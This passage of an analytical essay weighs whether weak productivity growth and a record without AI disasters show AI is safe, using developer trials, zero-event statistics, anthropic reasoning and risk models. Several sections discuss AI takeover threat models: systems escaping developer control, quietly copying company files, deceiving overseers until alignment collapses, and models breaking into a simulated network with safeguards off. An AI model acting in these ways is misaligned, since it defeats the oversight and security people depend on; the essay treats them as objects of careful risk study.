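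AI's part in the improvement is unclear. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) observes that productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, so the growth began before most firms had tried generative AI. AI's effect would also be hard to see in the figures. If AI saved Acemoglu's 27 per cent of the time on all of those 5.7 per cent of hours, the economy would have saved about 2 per cent of its working time, spread over several years. By comparison, the quarterly rate moved by 1.5 points between spring and summer, and nobody has established why.

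Studies of employment are also inconclusive. According to Karger and colleagues, Brynjolfsson and two co-authors found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a young person's employer had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

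AI shows up clearly in investment data. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* starts from the $380 billion of capital spending by the five largest American technology firms in 2025, which forecasters expected to roughly double in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. In the paper's model, the spending is rational only if there is a possible boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This result reflects what the firms' managers are betting on, and they could be wrong, since managers have overbuilt before.

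### Two trials with software developers

National statistics don't separate the effect of AI from everything else that happens to an economy, but a randomised trial can, at least for a few people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran one at METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

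The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 39 per cent longer, but the developers' error was large enough that many economists are now wary of surveys in which workers report how much AI helps them.

The tools in that trial date from early 2025. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks now took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so both intervals include zero.

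METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged some. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks can greatly reduce the measured saving. If a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5 per cent, and one such twenty-hour task, AI cuts the total time by about half, but a trial that excludes the long task would measure a saving of only 5 per cent.

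Other methods give larger and less certain figures. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found speedups of 5 to 25 per cent depending on the context, compared with about 6 per cent overall. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of those staff finished AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast. METR treats this as a soft upper bound because people choose to use AI where it helps most, and some of those tasks would not have been worth doing by hand.

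In programming, where AI has probably advanced furthest in ordinary work, careful researchers cannot yet say whether the productivity gain is closer to 10% or 100%. This uncertainty is a reason for caution about treating a small effect on the whole economy as a measurement of what AI can do.

### From small gains to small danger

The argument from weak productivity to low risk needs several things to be true, and they fail to different degrees.

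Treating low measured productivity as evidence of low danger requires the gains to be small, not just late or uncounted. Gains from general-purpose technologies usually arrive late, as economists in the previous section's survey repeatedly noted. GDP also counts mainly what people sell. A free chatbot's advice or a mathematical proof adds almost nothing to it, while a data centre adds to it during construction, before anyone has used it. Uncounted benefits are unlikely to hide an economic revolution, though. Nordhaus checked for this using data up to 2014 and found that the measurement errors were real but much too small.

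The argument also holds only if small productivity gains mean weak systems. But output depends on the slowest necessary step. If AI does nine-tenths of the work of approving a medicine in an afternoon and the clinical trial still takes six years, patients wait about six years. A company can also test a finished model for months before selling it, and during that time even a very capable model adds nothing to anyone's productivity.

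The argument's weakest assumption is that a technology must be economically important before it can be dangerous. In August 1945, two atomic bombs destroyed two cities. The project that built them had cost about $2 billion, less than 1 per cent of one year's American output, and no nuclear reactor supplied a public electricity grid until the 1950s. TFP data would have given no warning of the bombs. Harmful uses of AI could also arrive before economically important ones. Creating the pathogens that worry Noah Smith would take one capable group, not wide adoption of AI, and OpenAI's newest models added nothing to GDP when they broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network.

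The bottlenecks that hold back growth can also protect people from attackers. Someone who wants to start a pandemic has to make a pathogen as well as design it, and laboratory work is slow and easy to get wrong. A hacker, however, may need only one flaw in one program. Bottlenecks therefore offer some protection against certain dangers and very little against others, and productivity figures can't be used to tell which are which.

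Nordhaus treated economic growth and danger as separate questions. He thought the economic displacement of workers was far off and would give plenty of warning. But he offered no economic test for the dangers he discussed, which included autonomous weapons, rival powers racing to build superintelligent systems, and a single unethical designer who could release a machine without safeguards.

### The claims that weak growth does count against

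The figures are still relevant, because many warnings come with a forecast about the economy, and ordinary growth is evidence against those forecasts. Most industrial countries have had a productivity slowdown for decades, even as computers improved enormously. *Making AI Inevitable* argues that much of the research linking AI to productivity grew out of attempts to explain this slowdown.

Under Bayes' rule, ordinary productivity growth can count much more against one claim about AI than against another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the claim that AI will do most office work by the end of 2028 has a prior of 20 per cent, and the chance that productivity growth would still look ordinary in mid-2026 is 40 per cent if the claim is true and 90 per cent if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4/9, so observing ordinary growth lowers the odds from 1:4 to 1:9 and the probability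 to 10 per cent. Suppose the claim that AI will help a small group make a pandemic pathogen by the same date also has a prior of 20 per cent. Ordinary growth is almost as likely if this claim is true (say 85 per cent) as if it is false (90 per cent), so the probability falls only to about 19 per cent.

Weak growth therefore bears on predictions of mass unemployment within a few years, and on the fear that people will gradually lose control because firms and governments have handed most decisions to machines, since that requires AI to be in use almost everywhere. It also counts against one version of the extinction scenario, in which an AI system kills everyone and keeps running, because the system would need power stations and chip factories that run without people. One of the Stanford indicators comes close to measuring this by tracing each dollar spent on electronics through the supply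 chain and calculating the share that ends up paying for capital rather than human labour. A capital share of 100 per cent would mean that machines could reproduce themselves unaided. The share is flat or falling slightly, which is fairly good evidence that machines are not close to doing so, though this would not stop a system that is reckless about its own survival.

The figures provide almost no evidence about other risks, such as deliberate misuse by a small group or an AI system escaping its developer's control before the developer has sold it to anyone. They also provide little evidence about whether AI will speed up AI research, which is METR's reason for timing software developers. The leading AI companies together employ a few thousand researchers. If all those researchers began working three times as fast, the change would be far too small to see in the output of an economy with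 more than 150 million workers, and outsiders would have to learn of it from the companies' own records.

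## What a record without disasters shows

AI has not caused a catastrophe in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which is a more direct argument for safety than weak productivity. Statisticians have studied such records for decades, often to help surgeons and engineers judge the chance of something that has never happened to them.

### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation 100 times and no patient has died. The death rate so far is zero, but the operation could still kill. In "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983), James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand gave a simple rule for how high the true rate could be. If an event has not occurred in n trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is at most about 3/n, which is about 3 per cent for the surgeon's 100 operations.

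The derivation takes three lines. If each operation kills with probability p, all n patients survive with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for more than 30 trials. According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, the rule assumes that each trial has only two possible outcomes, that the trials are independent, and that the probability never changes. The last assumption fails if the surgeon improves with practice or starts accepting sicker patients.

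The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is. If the true death rate were above 3 per cent, fewer than one surgeon in twenty would perform 100 operations without a death. This doesn't mean the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3 per cent, because that probability also depends on how dangerous such operations usually are.

Four years is too short a record for the 3/n shortcut, but the full equation gives an upper limit of 53 per cent on the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, which rules out very little. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, so the limit there is 3.7 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear attack within a century would be about 98 per cent, but there would still be a roughly 5 per cent chance of going 81 years without one.

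Counting chatbot conversations instead of years makes n enormous, but it doesn't help. A billion conversations without a catastrophe put the upper limit on the risk at 3 in a billion per conversation, and that rate would produce three catastrophes, on average, in the next billion. Whatever the unit, the number of catastrophes the record allows for depends on how much exposure lies ahead compared with how much has already occurred.

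### Laplace's rule

The rule of three gives an upper limit. For a single estimate, people often use a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. After n trials without a failure, it puts the chance that the next one fails at

1/(n + 2).

For the surgeon this is 1 in 102, or just under 1 per cent. The rule in effect adds two imaginary operations to the record, one fatal and one not. It follows from Bayes' rule if the forecaster starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely. Each clean trial multiplies the weight on a rate p by (1 − p), which shifts weight towards low rates, and after n clean trials the weighted average rate is 1/(n + 2). Like the rule of three, this rule assumes that the true rate is constant.

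Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident.

For AI, the rule gives a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe next year, a figure nobody should take seriously. Before the first year, with no record, it would have given 1 in 2. If the forecaster had treated every daily rate as equally likely, instead of every yearly rate, the chance for that first year would have been 99.7 per cent. Both priors are meant to express complete ignorance, yet they give very different answers. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and recommends a prior that includes everything the forecaster already knows. With a record as short as AI's, most of the answer then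 comes from that prior.

People who worry about AI can misuse these rules as easily as people who don't, for example by treating an upper limit of 53 per cent as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose an operation has ten possible complications and none has occurred in 100 patients. The risk of each has an upper limit of 3 per cent, and adding the ten limits gives 30 per cent. But because no patient has had any complication, the upper limit on the risk of having at least one is still 3 per cent.

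### How much testing safety needs

Engineers have the same problem with machines that must almost never fail. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the standard for airliners, which allows a system fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This standard still leaves about a 10 per cent chance that the system will fail catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems.

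They then asked what a tester who starts out ignorant could learn from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds of another thousand. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine. A tester who has time for only a thousand hours but wants even odds of a million must almost believe, before testing begins, that the system will run that long without failing. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such a belief can be reasonable, but insist that it needs its own scientific basis.

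Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In tests of one military-style command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

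Kalra and Paddock did the calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). With human drivers in the United States, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, by the same rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. If the cars sometimes kill people, measuring their death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by then. Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles are enough to test for those.

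Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that a fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the distance in six weeks, and concluded that widespread use would be the true test. Society can learn from fatal crashes because everyone else is still there to count them and recall the cars, but it could not learn about extinction in the same way. To show from the record alone that the yearly chance of extinction from AI was below 1 in 10,000, governments would need 30,000 years without an extinction.

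### Is the next model like the last?

All these calculations assume exchangeability, which means that future cases are similar enough to past ones for the past frequency to still apply. More exactly, a forecaster who assumes it would give a set of outcomes the same probability in any order. If one of ten operations goes wrong and the forecaster can't tell the patients apart, the first operation is as likely to be the failure as the last. But suppose that exactly one of ten AI models, each more capable than the one before, has broken into a well-defended network. A forecaster would suspect the tenth model more than the first, so the models are not exchangeable.

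Trusting a new product because older ones worked relies on an assumption that Littlewood and Strigini call similarity. They describe two ways this can go wrong. The sample of older products may be too small, or the new product may have an important feature that none of the others had, so that it does not belong with them. More data about older products corrects only the first error. For software, they found no accepted measure of how similar two products are. They could not say, for example, how much a good record with automatic landing systems should reassure anyone about electronic flight controls.

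Every product is new in some way, and people rightly trust most of them. Exchangeability does not require the cases to be identical. As with Edinburgh's tram, a difference matters only if it affects the outcome, and a difference in capability plainly does. A model that cannot break into a network will have a perfect record of not doing so, regardless of what it would do if it could. The difference may also favour AI, since a newer model might be better trained and more reliable than the models that built up the record.

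In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers such estimates too uncertain to be informative, but also says that even a good count of deaths caused by AI would describe current technology and not the future systems that people worry about. Even a long record can mislead badly. Researchers have data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and deaths per attack follow a clear pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover attacks across three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers another seven. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the answer would be at least a thousand times smaller.

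A recent test of hacking ability shows how abruptly a clean record can end. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every run they completed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, had expected the network to hold for "a lot longer".

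The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

A limit calculated from one system's record may not hold for its successor. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in all of 12 attempts (an invented number). The equation behind the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 22 per cent for its chance of success on each attempt. If that limit had also applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs would have been about 1 in 74 million. The calculation was sound for GPT-5.6 Sol's own next attempt, but its failures were no guide to how its successor would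 perform. Someone who knew that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had beaten a smaller, weakly defended network in April had better reason to expect the change, but that evidence came from a test of what models can do, not from Zero Energy's own clean record.

### Three claims and five quiet years

The same point holds for danger in general, and Bayes' rule shows exactly where the record counts. Take three claims about AI, with invented priors:

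- **Harmless:** AI poses no danger of catastrophe at any level of capability. Prior 80 per cent.
- **Dangerous now:** AI is dangerous at every level of capability, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster each year. Prior 10 per cent.
- **Dangerous later:** AI is dangerous only above a level of capability that no system has yet reached. Prior 10 per cent.

Five years then pass without a disaster, and AI stays below the dangerous level throughout. If AI is harmless, five quiet years were certain. If it is dangerous now, the chance of five quiet years was 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If it is dangerous later, five quiet years were again certain, because the danger had not begun. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.8, 0.033 and 0.1, which add up to 0.933. Dividing each by that total gives the posteriors:

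| Quiet years | Harmless | Dangerous now | Dangerous later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 85.8% | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 87.8% | 1.2% | 11.0% |
| 20 | 88.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% |

A record without disasters steadily lowers the probability that AI is dangerous now, because disasters would be likely if it were. The record is not evidence against the claim that AI will be dangerous later. Twenty years without disasters were equally likely under "harmless" and "dangerous later", so the odds between them remain 8 to 1. The probability of "dangerous later" rises slightly, from 10 to 11.1 per cent, only because it gains a share of the probability that "dangerous now" has lost.

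A sceptic who points to the years without disasters is therefore partly right. Five such years lower the combined probability of the two dangerous claims from 20 per cent to 14.2 per cent, and people who predicted early disaster should admit that this weakens their case. But unless AI becomes more capable, the probability cannot fall below 11.1 per cent, however many years pass without a disaster.

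The mistake is to assume that a record without disasters still applies after the system changes. After five years without a disaster, the chance of one in the sixth is 0.7 per cent if AI stays below the dangerous level. If AI crosses that level at the start of the sixth year, and the yearly chance of disaster above it is also 20 per cent, the chance is 2.8 per cent, four times as high.

A record without disasters can count against "dangerous later" only if its supporters say in advance what level of ability they consider dangerous. Otherwise they can raise the level each time nothing happens, and sceptics are entitled to give the claim a low prior because no record could ever count against it. Suppose supporters do name their levels, and divide their 10 per cent equally among five of them, from the abilities of a good programmer to those of an entire research laboratory. If AI passes three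 of these levels and enough quiet years follow to rule out danger at each, 4 of the 10 points remain. With "dangerous now" ruled out as well, the probability of danger is 4 of the remaining 84 points, or just under 5 per cent.

### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so anyone who looks back on history will find that humanity has survived, however dangerous the past was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this biases estimates of the risk.

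Their main example is a supervolcano. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, on each of which a supervolcano has a 50 per cent chance of erupting during a certain period, and suppose that people survive only one eruption in ten. There is no eruption on 500 planets, and people survive on 50 of the rest. That leaves 550 planets where anyone can study the past, and on just 50 of them, or 1 in 11, will they find an eruption. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. In general, if an eruption has probability P and people survive it with probability Q, survivors find one in their past with probability

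PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The gap grows as eruptions become deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence. They use this to criticize Piet Hut and Martin Rees's 1983 argument that particle colliders were safe because cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for 4.5 billion years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. They object that nobody would be here to observe the result if a collision had destroyed the Earth.

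*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that this reasoning leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but long survival is also evidence that the rate is low. In the supervolcano model, the two effects cancel out.

Suppose 1,000 calm planets each have a 1 in 11 chance of an eruption in each period, and 1,000 violent planets each have a 1 in 2 chance. After ten periods, about 386 of the calm planets and 10 of the violent ones will have had exactly one eruption. Each eruption kills everyone nine times out of ten, so people survive on about 39 of these calm planets and 1 of the violent ones. Someone who finds a single eruption in their planet's past should therefore put the odds that it is calm at about 39 to 1. A safe observer who didn't yet know which planets had survivors would have compared 386 planets with 10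 and reached the same odds, because the deadliness of eruptions reduces both numbers by the same proportion.

Thomas makes the point with Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on a Mars that has no volcanoes. Jill could have seen humanity die out and Jack could not, but Thomas argues that they should draw the same conclusion because they know the same facts about Earth's history. Supporters of the anthropic shadow often compare Jack to someone who fishes with a net full of six-inch holes, catches only large fish, and so learns nothing about small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has such large holes. If its maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. One step in the argument is still open to dispute, because the number of people who ever live depends on the eruptions, and some philosophers think that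 a person's own existence is evidence about that number.

Thomas seems to be right, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had any other. The dispute makes a limited difference to assessing AI risk. Suppose the disaster in the claim "dangerous now" would certainly kill everyone. On the view of Ćirković and colleagues, five years without a disaster could not count against that claim, so its probability would stay at 10 per cent. On Thomas's view, it would fall to 3.5 per cent, as in the table. The claim that AI is dangerous later is unaffected on either view.

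The long record of human survival also does not show that the risk from AI is low. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years, and a 2019 study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall found that surviving this long is a million times more likely if the natural extinction rate is 1 in 100 million a year than if it is 1 in 14,000 a year. Thomas accepts that result and argues that it needs no correction for observation selection. The record puts an upper limit on the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, which were present throughout, but it provides no such limit for AI because there were no computers for almost all of that time. Ćirković and colleagues make the same point about man-made hazards in general.

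### When a clean record is strong evidence

A clean record is strong evidence of safety if a dangerous system would probably have caused harm that someone noticed. If a hospital finds out about only 30 per cent of the deaths that follow an operation, 100 operations with no known deaths are only as informative as 30 with complete follow-up, so the upper limit on the death rate is 10 per cent, not 3. Users will soon complain if a chatbot gives them the wrong train times. But a system that quietly copied a company's files might not be caught for months, if ever, so an absence of reports is much weaker evidence that no copying has happened.

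The trials also need to be independent. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program, hoping the versions will fail at different times. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A million copies of one AI model are even less independent, because they share every flaw. If a flaw appears only during a war or a financial panic, running a million copies for a year without either will reveal no more of it than running one copy would.

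Changes between versions should be small, and testers should be able to check them. Littlewood and Strigini note that makers of conventional machines build trust this way, by replacing the weakest part of a proven design and testing the new part. But in software, even a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, and they saw no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards.

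Some uses of AI come close to meeting these conditions. If a company has used the same model to sort its post for three years, and customers complain when letters are misdirected, those three years are good evidence of how the model will perform in the fourth. A newly released frontier model does not meet most of the conditions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had been in public use for only about two weeks when the institute published its results.

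## The demand for a tested model

Someone who understood what makes AI systems dangerous could judge a new one without relying on the clean safety record of earlier ones. In 2023 Tyler Cowen asked people who worry about AI to set out the causes of the danger in a mathematical model, publish it and let others test it.

### What Cowen asked for

In April that year, Cowen responded on his blog to a paper arguing that natural selection favours AIs over humans. According to New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023), his title ended "Model this!", and he admitted he could not see why the paper's author found the argument so forceful. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him explaining on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, that he had asked well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model of this process of how the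 world is supposed to end". He concluded that nobody had produced one in about twenty years of serious discussion.

Cowen compared AI with COVID and climate change, where people can judge a model's assumptions and check the model against data. He thought people worried about AI were instead writing very long online essays that piled up arguments and made readers anxious. The episode's description, reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), adds the political reason that he thinks they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that is far from certain.

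Zeke Hausfather and colleagues tested climate models by comparing 17 projections of global warming, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures that followed. Ten projections were consistent with the observations, and the number rose to 14 after the researchers corrected for wrong guesses about emissions and other outside influences. The physics in these models was more reliable than the modelers' guesses about what people would do. Similarly, the equations in COVID models for how an infection spreads worked better than the assumptions about how the public would react.

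In a comment that Marginal Revolution (2023) reposted, Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that his field had neglected formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk. But he doubted that a formal model would add much insight. He wanted to establish power-seeking AI as a credible scientific hypothesis, which he thought would be reason enough to investigate it.

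Other replies were more critical of the idea. One called any such model a pretence of knowledge, because nobody knows what future AI systems will want. Another compared the demand to asking, millions of years ago, for a tested model of the threat that the ancestors of humans posed to giant ground sloths. The apes and sloths lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed an ape. No trend in sloth deaths would have revealed the danger, and anyone who suggested that apes might invent weapons would have been telling a speculative story.

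### The models that critics offered

Several of Cowen's critics replied that models already existed. They named Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the computing power needed to train transformative AI, Tom Davidson's model of how fast AI might then improve, David Roodman's model of accelerating world output, and Robin Hanson's work on automation. All of these are mathematical, but they do not answer Cowen's question because they forecast when AI might transform the economy without explaining why the transformed economy would kill anyone.

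Joseph Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (2021) does reach the catastrophe. Carlsmith, a philosopher, multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. He gave a 65 per cent chance that people could build capable, planning AI systems by 2070, 80 per cent that they would have strong incentives to, and 40 per cent that safe versions would be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones. He then put the chance that some systems would seek power in very harmful ways at 65 per cent, the chance that this would disempower all of humanity at 40 per cent, and the chance that the result would be an existential catastrophe at 95 per cent:

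0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The multiplication is correct, but all six inputs are his own judgements, and doubling the two 40 per cent inputs would raise the original result to about 20 per cent. Some critics also object to the chain itself, because multiplying many probabilities tends to produce a small number and because a disaster might happen in a way the chain leaves out.

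The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, mapped the main disagreements about AI as a network of linked hypotheses, such as whether someone will build an advanced system, whether it will be misaligned, whether it will then do damage, and whether people could recover. Users can enter their own probabilities and see how the conclusion changes. Technical models can supply some of the inputs, and experts have to supply the rest. A defender of the project thought this reliance on experts was reasonable, because analysts estimating the chance of a war over Taiwan run war games and consult experts instead of solving equations.

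An objector replied that Cowen probably wanted an economic model, which would set out the incentives of AI companies, regulators, thieves and the AI systems themselves, and derive what they would do. MTAIR starts from a set of beliefs about AI, including the belief that a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, and works out what follows. A small simulation that someone built in response to the EconTalk interview also started from that belief. Alignment in the simulation improved at first, then collapsed once AI systems became better at deceiving people than people were at overseeing them. The builder sent it to Cowen, who agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

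Even a published mathematical model may not satisfy Tyler Cowen. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why he did not accept the economist Chad Jones's model of growth, Cowen answered that it depended too heavily on one factor, population, and did not predict very well. So he values successful prediction most, although he also argues that nobody can foresee where a technology like AI will lead.

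### Growiec and Prettner's planner

The closest thing to what Cowen requested comes from two economists. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the path to extinction, or to permanent disempowerment, into four steps. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the important decisions with probability p₂. It is misaligned from the start with probability p₃. If it starts out aligned, it may still resist correction when its aims later turn out to be wrong, with probability p₄. The total is

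p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50 per cent, p(doom) is 12.5 + 6.25, or about 19 per cent. Very different beliefs can lead to almost the same figure:

| Belief | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows anything | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| AI is coming, but people will probably stay in charge | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| AI will probably take over, but will probably be benign | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

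Growiec and Prettner chose these inputs, which they call rough guesses, to match p(doom) figures that well-known people had already given. The formula therefore provides no new evidence about how likely extinction is.

The paper's real subject is how much risk would be worth taking. Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who can keep today's economy, growing at 1.75 per cent a year, or accept an AI takeover. If the AI is aligned, consumption grows at perhaps 30 per cent a year. If not, everyone dies at once. Let W₀ be the total welfare from declining the gamble and W₁ the welfare from winning it, with later years counting for less. The planner should gamble only if (1 − p)W₁ is greater than W₀, so the largest acceptable risk is

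p = 1 − W₀/W₁.

The answer depends overwhelmingly on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Most estimates from people's behaviour put it above 1. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the results are:

| θ | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

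The fall occurs because welfare has a ceiling when θ is above 1. At θ = 1.5, a year of consumption C is worth 2(1 − 1/√C), which is always less than 2. C is a multiple of bare subsistence, and working backwards from the paper's results gives about 47,000 for today. This looks like a year's consumption in dollars, which would make subsistence one dollar a year. With C at 47,000, people already have 99.5 per cent of the highest possible welfare, so no amount of growth could justify even a 1 per cent risk of extinction.

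If subsistence is instead $1,000 a year, roughly the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, today's C is 47, people have about 85 per cent of the maximum, and the acceptable risk rises to 9 per cent, more than thirty times as high. Growiec and Prettner describe their conclusions as robust, and their tables cover a wide range of values for growth, discounting and θ. But the tables hold today's consumption fixed, and the acceptable risk depends heavily on it.

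Discounting also has the odd effect that, at θ = 1.5, the planner would accept *certain* extinction provided it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, everything after that counts for less than 0.3 per cent of the total. Growiec and Prettner also assume that very fast growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If people could have most of the growth and stay in charge, the planner would have little reason to risk a takeover.

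Seven journals rejected the paper without sending it to referees, and a referee at another complained that its probabilities lacked empirical support. Growiec lists it as appearing in *Economic Modelling* in 2026. Cowen wants people who worry about AI risk to publish in journals, but some of those journals want data that could exist only after the event. Peer review also has limits. The April 2026 version, whose acknowledgements mention two anonymous reviewers, gives the acceptable risk at θ = 1.5 as 0.0028 per cent in the text, but its table shows a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28 per cent.

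### The errors in AI 2027

Cowen's best evidence for peer review came from AI 2027, a forecast that had not been peer reviewed. Published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, it is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. An accompanying model forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The model did not cover whether such an AI would harm anyone.

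The model was based on METR's measurements of time horizons. A system has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds, 80 per cent of the time in this case, at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecasters started with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In one version, to which they gave a weight of about 40 per cent, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. The time needed for all future doublings is then

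4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out in June 2025 that the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. Someone else reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and it still gave a median arrival date of 2035 for superhuman coders.

Titotal found other faults. When run backwards, the model implied that AI research was going 66 per cent faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters estimated the speedup from AI tools at 3 to 30 per cent. A graph the team had shared widely did not come from the model. In a second method, which the team preferred, the forecasters fitted a curve to benchmark scores but then entered their own guesses for the date they were supposed to get from the curve.

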